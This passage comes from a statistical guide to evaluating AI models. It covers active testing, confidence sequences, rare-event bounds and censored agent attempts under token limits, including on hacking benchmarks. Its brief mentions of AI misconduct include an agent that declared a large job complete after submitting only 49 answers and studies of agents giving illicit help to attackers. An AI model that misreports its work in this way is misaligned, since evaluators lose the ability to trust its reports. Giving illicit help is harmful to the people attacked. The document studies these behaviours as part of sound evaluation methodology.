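The weights work only if every answer had some chance of selection. If the pharmacist never reviews answers the judge scores with high confidence, no weight can correct for the judge's mistakes on them. Very small chances are also a problem, because an answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts 1,000 times when it is selected, which can swing the whole estimate. Evaluators therefore set a minimum chance, usually by mixing in a small equal chance for every answer.

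When selection goes one answer at a time and never repeats an answer, the chances change after every draw. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use weights designed for this case. With N answers in the pool and n marks in total, the answer in draw number m gets the weight

1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) × chance of selection) − 1 )

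If all remaining items are equally likely to be selected, each has a chance of 1/(N − m + 1), so the last bracket is zero and every weight is 1. If 200 items are drawn from a pool of 1,000 and the first one drawn had twice the equal chance of selection, its weight is about 0.6.

Berrada and colleagues used a small model to predict the correct labels, and favored items for labeling where its predictions differed from those of the model under test. On four text-classification tasks, this lowered the squared error by 32% on average compared with random selection. A random sample would need about 50% more labels to match that. The small model could be a tenth the size of the model under test and needed only a few labeled examples in its prompt. The tests used Llama 2 models, which were released in 2023.

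The method did badly on one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, in which some reviews had the wrong label. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews whose labels had the lowest probability under the tested model, and found that 75% were wrong. The problem disappeared when they removed the 136 reviews with the least probable labels. Wrong labels do the most damage on items that look easy, because the method seldom selects these items and gives them a large weight when it does. Two pharmacists should therefore mark any answer with a very large weight.

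### CELEUS round by round

The weights correct the score, but the interval still holds only if the number of marks doesn't depend on the results. *CELEUS*, from June 2026, combines surrogate scores and unequal selection with a confidence sequence, so that the evaluator can also stop at any moment. After each new mark it computes a reading of the pool mean:

reading = (known marks + predictions for the answers not yet marked) / N + (new mark − its prediction) / (N × chance of selection)

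The first part of the reading uses predictions for the answers that haven't been marked, and the second part corrects those predictions. Suppose the company measures the unsafe rate and has marked 200 of its 1,000 answers, 60 of them unsafe. The predictions for the other 800 add up to 200 unsafe answers, so the first part is 260/1,000, or 26%. The next answer has a predicted unsafe probability of 20% and a 1 in 400 chance of being selected, twice what it would be if all 800 were equally likely. If it is unsafe, the correction is (1 − 0.2) × 400/1,000, or 32 points, and the reading is 58%. If it is safe, the correction is (0 − 0.2) × 400/1,000, or −8 points, and the reading is 18%.

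Like Hsu and Shekhar's readings, these are right on average however bad the predictions are. The average correction is the sum of each remaining answer's correction times its chance of selection. That chance cancels the one in the divisor, leaving the total error of all the remaining predictions divided by N. Better predictions and better selection only make the readings vary less. In its experiments, *CELEUS* guarantees every remaining answer at least 40% of the chance it would have under equal selection, so no correction is more than 2.5 times its size under equal selection.

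The interval comes from gamblers who bet against candidate values, as in the section on confidence sequences, but here they bet on these readings instead of single marks. A candidate drops out when the gambler betting against it reaches 40 units instead of 20, because this part of the method uses only half of the 5% error budget. The score that accompanies the interval uses weights like those of Berrada and colleagues. It is unbiased if the number of marks is fixed, but not if the stopping point depends on the results.

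In the experiments, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters guided the testing of models several times larger, and each run stopped when the 95% interval was 5 points wide. The table shows the median number of labels:

| Task | Pool | Standard betting interval, equal selection | CELEUS without predictions, equal selection | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
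| MMLU (general knowledge) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54%, 60% and 62% fewer labels than the standard betting interval. Much of this saving came from how it builds the readings and the interval, since the version without predictions already used 37% to 46% fewer labels. Adding predictions and selection reduced the remaining labels by another 18% to 37%.

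As with the stopping methods in earlier sections, a fixed random sample of the right size would have needed even fewer results. An ordinary 95% interval for one planned analysis needs at most 1,537 yes-or-no results to be 5 percentage points wide, about half the lowest figure in the table.

The method also needs the model's answers to the whole pool before it starts, because they determine which ones the pharmacist marks. It saves the pharmacist's time but not the cost of running the model, so it is a poor fit for expensive agent tasks.

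### When the same marks choose the groups

*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of marks needed by dividing the pool into groups within which scores vary little. A group whose answers are nearly all safe needs few marks, so the evaluator can mark more answers in mixed groups. On three benchmarks, the method evaluated GPT-4o with 20% to 40% fewer items than a full run. Wang and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid for a given set of groups, but their algorithm uses the marks to redraw the groups after every new mark.

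*CELEUS* objects that the proof doesn't cover this. Suppose safe and unsafe answers are scattered at random, so no grouping can help. Cer-Eval puts each unmarked answer in the same group as the most similar marked answer. One group then forms around marked answers that were unsafe and another around those that were safe. The marks hardly vary within each group, so the interval is narrow, but the unmarked answers in both groups are still a random mix of safe and unsafe. The algorithm also tries several groupings and keeps the one with the narrowest interval, which makes the problem worse.

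In a simulation chosen to test this weakness, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value in 16.1% of runs, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. Wang and colleagues had found no misses in their tests, which repeated each scenario 20 times. Both results can be right, because the error depends on how misleading the groups are, and Cer-Eval's interval formula is conservative enough to offset some of it. *CELEUS* describes the objection as a gap in the proof, not a fault in adaptive grouping itself. An evaluator can avoid the problem by forming the groups from earlier models' results, or from a first batch of marks excluded from the interval.

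### Uncertainty that marking cannot remove

The betting part of CELEUS gives an interval for the pool mean. To cover the population mean as well, the method spends the other half of the 5% error budget on the possibility that the pool is unrepresentative. It widens the interval on each side by a fixed allowance from Hoeffding's inequality:

allowance = √( ln(2 / 0.025) / (2N) )

For a pool of 1,000 answers, the allowance is √(4.38 / 2,000), or about 4.7 points each way. Because N is the size of the pool, marking more answers doesn't shrink the allowance, and the interval would be more than 9 points wide even if the pharmacist marked all 1,000. Getting the interval down to the 5 points used in the experiments would take a pool of more than 3,500 answers. The experiments used pools of 68,000 or more, for which the allowance is below 0.6 points.

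Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger allowance than necessary. For 1,000 answers with a 30% unsafe rate, the normal approximation at the same error level gives about 3.2 percentage points. But any claim about the population needs some allowance, so a company with a small pool should spend any additional money on new prompts rather than more ratings.

### A fixed budget with a narrower interval

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, January 2026) introduced Factorized Active Querying. The evaluator decides in advance how many questions to ask, so can't stop flexibly, and gets one interval at the end. The method estimates accuracy on a fixed set of questions, so the interval doesn't need to account for a wider population.

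The method uses a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly to estimate a few hidden skills for each model and how much each question depends on them. For a new model, it first chooses questions that will reveal the model's skills quickly, then favors questions whose outcome is hard to predict. Each answer updates the predictions, and a correction like the one in CELEUS keeps the estimate unbiased even if the method's assumptions about hidden skills are wrong. By default, the method spreads 5% of the selection probability equally over all questions, so that each one always has some chance of being chosen.

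The estimate is exactly unbiased at the planned number of questions, but the interval's coverage only approximates the stated level, and only when that number is large. Wu and colleagues considered an exact interval based on a standard inequality, but with 1,200 questions it would have extended 157 points on either side of the estimate, on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Method | Target | When the interval is valid | What it saves |
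|---|---|---|---|
| Difference estimator | Pool or population mean | At the planned number of marks, approximately | Human marks |
| Factorized Active Querying | Pool mean | At the planned number of questions, approximately | Model runs and marks |
| CELEUS | Pool or population mean | At any stopping time | Human marks |
| Cer-Eval | Population mean | At any stopping time, if the groups are fixed beforehand | Model runs and marks |

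Wu and colleagues tested the method on 2,200 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from 2,200 earlier models. When the earlier results were complete, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as equal selection to reach the same precision. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than a percentage point at the smallest budgets.

The comparison with equal selection favors the new method. In Wu and colleagues' formula, equal selection decides independently at random whether to include each question, then divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions. The actual number of questions varies by chance, which adds noise. For a model that is right half the time, the variance is about twice that of a random sample of fixed size. A fairer comparison is with the best of the other methods they tried, which also used earlier results.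 The new method needed about 40% to 55% as many questions as those methods did.

The gain depends on having results from earlier models. With only 0.1% of those results available, the advantage over the other methods was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a benchmark with no earlier results, the method used what it had learned from another benchmark, and equal selection would have needed at most 1.32 times as many questions to match it. Wu and colleagues expect no improvement when there are no earlier results to draw on, so a company testing its first model on new prompts would do as well with a plain random sample.

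## Rare behaviours and stopping after few or no events

Suppose the company wants to know how often its model recommends a lethal dose, and expects this in fewer than 1% of answers. A run that stops early may then contain one such answer or none. The usual formula doesn't work here, because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no such answers.

### What a clean run rules out

If the behaviour has a rate of p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no event in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

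(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 attempts with no events, the upper limit is 1%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this *rule of three* in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 observations, although even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact limit is 14%. Shorter runs exclude much less:

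| Attempts without an event | Upper limit | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a disaster. They applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limit on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

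The limit stays valid under repeated checking as long as no event has occurred since the first attempt. Suppose the true rate is 3%. The limit drops below 3% only after 99 clean attempts, and the chance of getting that far is just under 5%, however often the company checks. The limit is no longer valid if the company restarts its count after an event, because even a model with a 5% rate will eventually produce 300 clean attempts in a row. If one or more events have occurred, the company needs a number of attempts fixed in advance or a confidence sequence.

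Repeats of the same prompt can make a clean run look more informative than it is. Suppose the 300 attempts are five answers to each of 60 prompts, and the model always recommends a lethal dose on 2% of prompts and never on the others. The run has a 30% chance of being clean, compared with 0.2% for 300 different prompts. Without assumptions about how the behaviour varies between prompts, the company can count only 60 observations, which gives an upper limit of 4.9% for the rate in the population.

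Missed events also raise the upper limit on the true rate. If the pharmacist overlooks a third of the lethal recommendations and finds none in a run of 300, the limit is 1.5%, not 1%.

Using an upper limit as an estimate can distort later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose the company tests for ten behaviours, with 300 clean attempts for each. Adding the ten limits of 1% each suggests a total rate of up to 10%. But if the ten rates added up to more than 1%, the chance of all ten runs being clean would be below 5%, so the correct limit for the total is 1%.

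*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian analysis that uses what is already known about the behaviour. Priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers when there are no events. After 300 clean attempts, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives an average rate of 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives half that. Since the data can't be used to decide which is better, a company that uses a Bayesian analysis should explain where its prior came from.

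### Stopping at the first event

A company looking for a rare behaviour will be tempted to stop as soon as it finds one. If that happens at attempt N, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1/N, and it is badly biased. Its average over repeated runs is

average of 1/N = p/(1 − p) × ln(1/p)

For a true rate of 10%, the average estimate is about 26%. One run in ten ends at the first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%, and no run can give an estimate of 0% to offset it. The relative error grows as the behaviour gets rarer. At a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%.

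A company can stop a run at the first event if it needs to know only whether the behaviour occurs, not how often. It may have decided in advance not to release a model that recommends a lethal dose even once during testing, or it may want to know whether an agent can complete a certain attack at all. It can then report what happened and at which attempt. If the event came at attempt 7, the 95% lower limit for the rate is 0.7% and the 95% upper limit is 39%, so the run gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate.

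A person should check the event before the company acts on it. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one answer in 95% of runs of 300 harmless answers.

### Counting up to a planned number of events

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a better rule for estimating a rate in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). He considers counting 1,000 blood cells to find how common one type is. If the answer is 20%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is needlessly precise for many purposes. If the answer is 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the result isn't significantly different from an estimate of 2%. No fixed number of attempts gives the same relative accuracy at every rate. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives this as the reason its estimators must be sequential.

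Haldane's solution, now known as *inverse binomial sampling*, is to fix the number of events instead of the number of attempts. The company continues until the r-th event, at attempt N, and reports

unbiased estimate = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Haldane's *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) proves that this is unbiased. As in the earlier example of path counting, it is the proportion of events among all attempts except the last. The ordinary proportion r/N is too high on average, but less so as r grows. For a true rate of 10%:

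| Stop at event number | Average attempts | Average of r/N | Average of (r − 1)/(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 12.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0% | 10% |

Suppose the company plans to stop at the fifth lethal recommendation, which comes at attempt 400. The estimate is 4/399, or 1.0%, compared with an ordinary proportion of 5/400, or 1.25%. For r events in N attempts, Haldane's approximate variance is r(N − r) / (N²(N − 1)), which gives a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points here. For rare behaviours, the relative standard error depends almost entirely on r. It is about 32% with ten events and 10% with a hundred.

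The drawback is that the company can't know in advance how long the run will last. Five events take 500 attempts on average at a rate of 1%, and 5,000 at 0.1%. The company can cap the number of attempts and still get an unbiased estimate. If the run reaches the cap with fewer than r events, the company reports the ordinary proportion of events to attempts, because in that case the last attempt didn't have to be an event.

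### Choosing between two rates

A company may only need to know whether the model's rate of a behaviour is above or below a threshold. Suppose it would accept a rate of 1% and reject a rate of 5%, and it wants at most about a 5% chance of each error, rejecting at 1% or accepting at 5%. Wald (1945) developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for decisions like this in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After every attempt, the company updates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far if the rate is 5% divided by their probability if it is 1%. An attempt without an event multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and an attempt with one multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

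Let α be the accepted chance of choosing 5% when the rate is 1%, and β the accepted chance of choosing 1% when it is 5%. The company chooses 5% once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 19, and 1% once it falls to β/(1 − α) = 1/19. With no events, the ratio is 0.0535 after 71 attempts and 0.0513 after 72. Since 1/19 is 0.0526, the run ends at attempt 72. Each event postpones that decision by 40 attempts:

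| Events so far | Choose 1% at attempt | Choose 5% if the latest event came by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

If the true rate is 1%, the test takes roughly 110 attempts on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 181. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average when the true rate equals one of the two rates being tested.

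Choosing 1% means that the results are at least 19 times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 5%. It doesn't show that the rate is 1% or less, and it gives little information about the rates in between. After 72 clean attempts, the ordinary one-sided upper limit is still 4.1%. If a model's true rate is 3%, about a third of runs end with 1% being chosen, and at 2.5% about half do.

The company can claim that its model passed a test that a model with a rate of 5% or more would fail about 95% of the time. If that is all it needs, it could use a simpler test in which the model must complete 59 attempts without a single event, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. Wald's test requires 72 clean attempts because it also lets a model pass after one or more events. To show that the rate is below 1% with the simpler test, the company needs 299 clean attempts.

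### optstop's safeguard for low rates

Stopping on precision is riskier when successes are rare, because a string of failures soon produces a narrow interval. optstop ends a group's run once its credible interval is narrow enough. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it guards against this risk by multiplying the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the threshold. If the threshold is 5 percentage points, the interval must therefore be narrower than 1 point. optstop also makes the slope limit for its fallback rule five times stricter.

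Pilditch justifies this with *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts has an ability that a model with no successes may lack, so stopping before the first success can change the conclusion.

He tested the safeguard on simulated pass/fail results for 200 items with ten attempts each. In the data meant to represent a 1% success rate, the actual rate was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With the factor of 5, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used between 1,590 and 1,920 of the 2,000 attempts and improved accuracy only a little.

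However, Pilditch ran this test with the safeguard set to apply below 10% instead of the default 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above the default threshold, so if optstop uses that estimate to decide whether the safeguard applies, the default settings would have let the run stop at 120 attempts anyway. An evaluator who expects a rate near 1% should raise the threshold. Optstop is unsuitable for much rarer behaviours because its model for pass/fail scores doesn't allow any item a success rate below 0.25%.

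The safeguard also covers only the outcome that the evaluator scores as a success. Pilditch made it one-sided on purpose, because rare failures matter less when measuring how well a model does something it clearly can do. In a safety evaluation, rare failures may be what matters most. If the company scores a safe answer as 1, a model that is unsafe in 0.5% of answers has a success rate of 99.5%, and the safeguard never applies. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, 68 safe answers in a row already give a 97% interval narrower than 5 percentage points, while the ordinary upper limit for the unsafe rate is still 4.3%. The company should score an unsafe answer as the success so that the safeguard covers it.

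### Certifying a rate against a limit

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies sequential testing to single prompts. The method asks the model the same question repeatedly, and an automatic checker marks each answer as valid or as a violation. After n answers, it computes an interval that extends

√( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

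on either side of the violation rate so far, where δ is the accepted chance of error. If the whole interval is at or below a chosen limit, the prompt counts as feasible and the user gets the next answer. If the whole interval is above the limit, or the attempts run out, the user gets no answer.

Mohandas describes the interval as a confidence sequence and credits earlier work by Howard and colleagues, but the formula doesn't support this. With δ at 5%, it allows a 5% chance of error after one answer, 5%/2 after two, 5%/3 after four, 5%/4 after eight, and so on. Even with only one look each time the sample doubles, these chances add up without limit. A sharp form of the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far running averages stray from the true value, implies that if the true rate is 50%, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually.

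A proven bound is wider. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give one that, for pass/fail results, extends

0.85 × √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n )

After 300 answers, this is 11.7 points on either side, compared with 9.9 for Mohandas's formula. The flaw probably does little harm in short runs, because the underlying inequality is conservative. But an evaluator who wants the stated guarantee at every stopping time should use a proven bound.

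Mohandas tested a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, using a limit of 40% and at most 40 answers per question. All the easy questions came out as feasible, after 9.3 answers on average, and all the hard ones as infeasible, after 6.1. Both averages are impossible with the stated formula and δ at 5%, because the interval can't fall entirely below 40% before the 17th answer, even with no violations, or entirely above 40% before the 7th, even if every answer is a violation. The experiments must therefore have used a different formula or different settings.

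A limit of 40% is also very loose. Mohandas reports no violations among the answers that users received and attributes this to the method's construction, but the method promises only that at most 40% of such answers are violations. It becomes expensive at the limits that matter for rare behaviours. To certify a rate of 1% or less at the 95% level, the company would need this many answers without a single violation:

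| Method | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| Zero-event upper limit | 299 |
| Betting interval, with the staking rule described earlier | 984 |
| Mohandas's formula | about 32,300 |
| Howard and colleagues' bound | about 45,400 |

The last two methods need so many answers because their intervals, like Hoeffding's, don't narrow when violations are rare. Howard and colleagues recommend their formula only when a simple closed form is essential, and *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes that bounds of this type tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. For a limit of 1%, the zero-event rule needs the fewest answers as long as no violations occur. If the company wants the option to continue after a violation, it should plan on a betting interval from the start, because switching methods after seeing one would increase the chance of error.

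## Attempts cut off before they finish

Evaluators limit an agent's attempts by tokens, time or turns (steps in which the model acts or replies), and the kind of limit affects which attempts end early. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which compares ways of condensing an agent's record of its work, sorts unsolved attempts by how they ended. On a set of programming tasks, one model often ran out of time under some of these methods, while another often ran out of turns. Raising only the turn limit would have done little for the first model.

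### Three scores from the same attempts

Suppose the company runs its agent once on each of 100 tasks, with a limit of 3 million tokens per attempt. From the logs it can also work out how many attempts had finished at lower limits. The last three columns score the unfinished attempts in different ways:

| Limit | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Counted as failures | Dropped | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
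| 1 million | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 75% | 30–90% |
| 2 million | 48 | 22 | 30 | 48% | 69% | 48–78% |
| 3 million | 54 | 31 | 15 | 54% | 64% | 54–69% |

Counting unfinished attempts as failures, as Inspect nearly always does, correctly estimates how often the agent succeeds within the limit. If the company wants to know what the agent could do without a limit, 54% is too low unless all 15 unfinished attempts would have failed. The last column gives the range of possible results for these 100 attempts.

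Dropping the unfinished attempts gives the accuracy of the answers that arrived in time, which falls from 75% to 64% as the token limit rises, even though the agent solves more tasks. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) point out in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* that each budget produces a different group of finished answers, so their accuracy doesn't measure the same thing at every budget. The 75% at a limit of 1 million tokens is higher than the agent could reach even if all 15 attempts still running at 3 million succeeded.

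As with a deadline for the whole run, dropping unfinished attempts overstates success when long attempts succeed less often, as they do here. It understates success when right answers take longer than wrong ones. For example, if the agent gives up immediately on 50 of 100 tasks and would solve the rest just after the time limit, dropping the unfinished attempts gives a success rate of 0% instead of 50%.

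Dropping unfinished attempts can also distort comparisons between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, describes how Model E typically used up its whole token limit on failed attempts, while Model F gave up long before reaching its limit. Dropping unfinished attempts would remove most of Model E's failures and keep most of Model F's.

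Jiang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran ten model configurations ten times on each of 2,787 mathematics questions. The weaker configurations mostly failed by giving a wrong answer, while most of the stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. The model with the most correct answers was an exception, because its answers were short and seldom reached the token limit.

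Evaluators can estimate results under lower limits from the log of a longer run, without running the agent again. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which may not be true if it is told its limit and hurries as the limit approaches.

### Cut-offs at different points

So far every attempt had the same limit. Now suppose the company starts the tasks in random order over several days and has to shut down the run before the last ones finish. Some attempts stop after 1 million tokens, some after 2 million, and the rest get the full 3 million. Statisticians call an attempt *censored* if it was cut off before its outcome was known. The company sees these results:

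| Tokens used | Running at start | Correct | Wrong | Cut off at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 million | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 1–2 million | 40 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 2–3 million | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Counting all 35 censored attempts as failures now gives a success rate of 44%. That is too low even as an estimate of success within 3 million tokens, because 30 of those attempts were cut off before using that many. Dropping the censored attempts gives 68%. The full run gave 54%.

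The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, published in 1958, uses each attempt for as long as it ran. It calculates the share of attempts that finish in each interval, counting only those still running at its start, and multiplies the shares that don't finish:

chance of still running = product of (1 − finished / running at start)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%, the same as in the full run. To estimate success, the company multiplies the chance of reaching each interval by the share of attempts that succeed in it, and adds up the results:

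success within 3 million tokens = 30% + 60% × 12/40 + 30% × 2/10 = 54%

The same calculation for wrong answers gives 31%, so the three possible states add up to 100%. Wrong answers are a *competing outcome*, because an attempt that ends in one can no longer succeed. Jiang and colleagues use the same approach, but with smooth curves over the token count instead of three intervals.

Applying the Kaplan–Meier formula to successes alone and treating wrong answers as censored gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 61%, which is seven points too high. The formula assumes that a censored attempt could still have succeeded later, but an agent that has given its final answer can't. The error would be just as large if nobody had shut the run down. An agent that has irreversibly deleted a file it needs can't succeed either, so its attempt belongs with the wrong answers even if it keeps running.

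The censored run gives a less precise estimate than the full run, with a standard error of 6.3 points instead of 5.0. The last six points of the 54% come from two successes in ten attempts. The method also can't estimate success beyond 3 million tokens, because no attempt ran longer than that.

If all attempts have the same limit and nothing else cuts them off, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just the observed share at each budget, so the curve presents the results clearly but doesn't correct them. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), for example, uses Kaplan–Meier curves to show how many strategies an attacker tries before an agent first gives illicit help. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses them for agents followed for at most 20 steps.

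### When the cut-off depends on the outcome

The calculation assumes that the 20 attempts cut off after 1 million tokens would have done as well as the 40 that continued. This is reasonable if those 20 were the last to start in a random order, but not if someone chose which attempts to end.

Suppose staff stop 20 attempts at 1 million tokens because they look stuck, and none of these would have succeeded within 3 million. The other 40 then include all 24 of the later successes. Treating the 20 as censored gives 30% + 60% × 24/40 = 66%, which is 12 points too high. Counting them as failures gives the correct 54%. How to score a cut-off attempt therefore depends on why it was stopped, so the company should record the reason each time.

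Some unplanned cut-offs are still related to whether the attempt would have succeeded. For example, crashes from running out of memory mostly end attempts at large tasks, which may also be the hardest.

The company can check whether the censored attempts have the same mix of topics and start times as the others. A match is reassuring but doesn't prove that the outcomes would have been similar. A better test is to resume a random sample of the censored attempts and let them finish.

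*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build efficient tools to do large amounts of work, re-examined runs that had ended at a limit of 5 million tokens. With the limit switched off, some improved substantially and others did not, so it would be wrong to assume that all of them would have failed or that all would have succeeded. Of the 60 original runs, 39 had ended on their own, and many of the weak results had nothing to do with the budget. One agent submitted 49 answers to a job with millions of cases and declared it complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

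### How much larger budgets add

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports how the limit affected success on hacking tasks in tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI gave models released in or before November 2025 up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. A compaction tool summarised earlier work so that it fitted into the model's limited memory. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

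Attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. The main expense comes from running many tasks several times. AISI cautions that its samples, though large enough to show the trend, were too small to give precise success rates.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to seven benchmarks and 12 models, although no benchmark covered all 12. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 made ten attempts at each task. In five of these attempts, but not the other five, the model learned after each answer whether it was correct. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. For each budget, the researchers calculated the share of attempts that had already produced a correct answer.

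They compared their limits with the largest budgets typical of published evaluations, some of which they had to estimate from time or turn limits:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
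| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are averages, and individual models' gains varied widely. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because their budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the small typical budget.

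In these results, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model didn't identify that answer as correct and later replaced it. This means the curves can never fall. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks.

The other feature is a *repetition guard*, which ended an attempt when another model judged at least three successive answers to be equivalent. When models were told whether their answers were correct, the guard ended 86% of unsolved attempts on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. Most unsolved attempts therefore ended before using their full budget, so a curve may flatten because of the guard as well as the model's limits. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a property of their procedure, not as proof that more tokens can't help.

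More tokens don't help on every hacking benchmark. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a substantially larger token budget hardly improved Model E's results on Cybench. Evaluators have to measure how scores change with the budget for their own model and tasks. Published scores are often no guide to that relationship, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed didn't state a token limit.

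Irregular suggests choosing a limit by *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. In Irregular's example, assuming each attempt uses all the tokens of the interval in which it ends, the cost per success is 3.3 million tokens with a limit of 1 or 2 million and 3.5 million with a limit of 3 million, but the agent completes six more tasks with the highest limit. A company that wants to know what an attacker with plenty of money could achieve shouldn't choose the limit with the lowest cost per success.

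### Why newer models can lose more under a fixed limit

Suppose an old model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, using fewer than 2 million tokens on each. A new model can solve the same 50 and another 20 that need 10 million tokens each. With a limit of 2 million tokens per task, both score 50%. With a limit of 10 million, the new model scores 70% and the old one still scores 50%.

AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that only newer models can solve. AISI estimates that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

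The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. A model's *80% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

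McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained from a tenfold budget increase after it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models clearly gained more on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks. Newer models also needed fewer tokens for some tasks, so a fixed limit holds them back less on those tasks. An evaluator who compares generations of models should run all of them up to the same high limit and compare the full curves of score against budget.

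### Ending a hopeless attempt early

When the token limit is high, a stuck agent may use many tokens before its attempt ends. Stopping the attempt early is safe if its score can no longer change. For example, the attempt has already failed if the agent's only allowed answer was wrong, or if a check shows that the agent has destroyed data it can't replace.

An attempt that looks hopeless usually isn't certain to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recognise when they can no longer finish a task within the budget. They recorded complete attempts by five models in four settings, including software repair and a simulated warehouse. For every turn, they then replayed the attempt up to that point and asked the same model whether it could still finish within the budget. Because the original attempts had continued, the researchers could see what would have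 happened if they had stopped each one when the model first answered "impossible".

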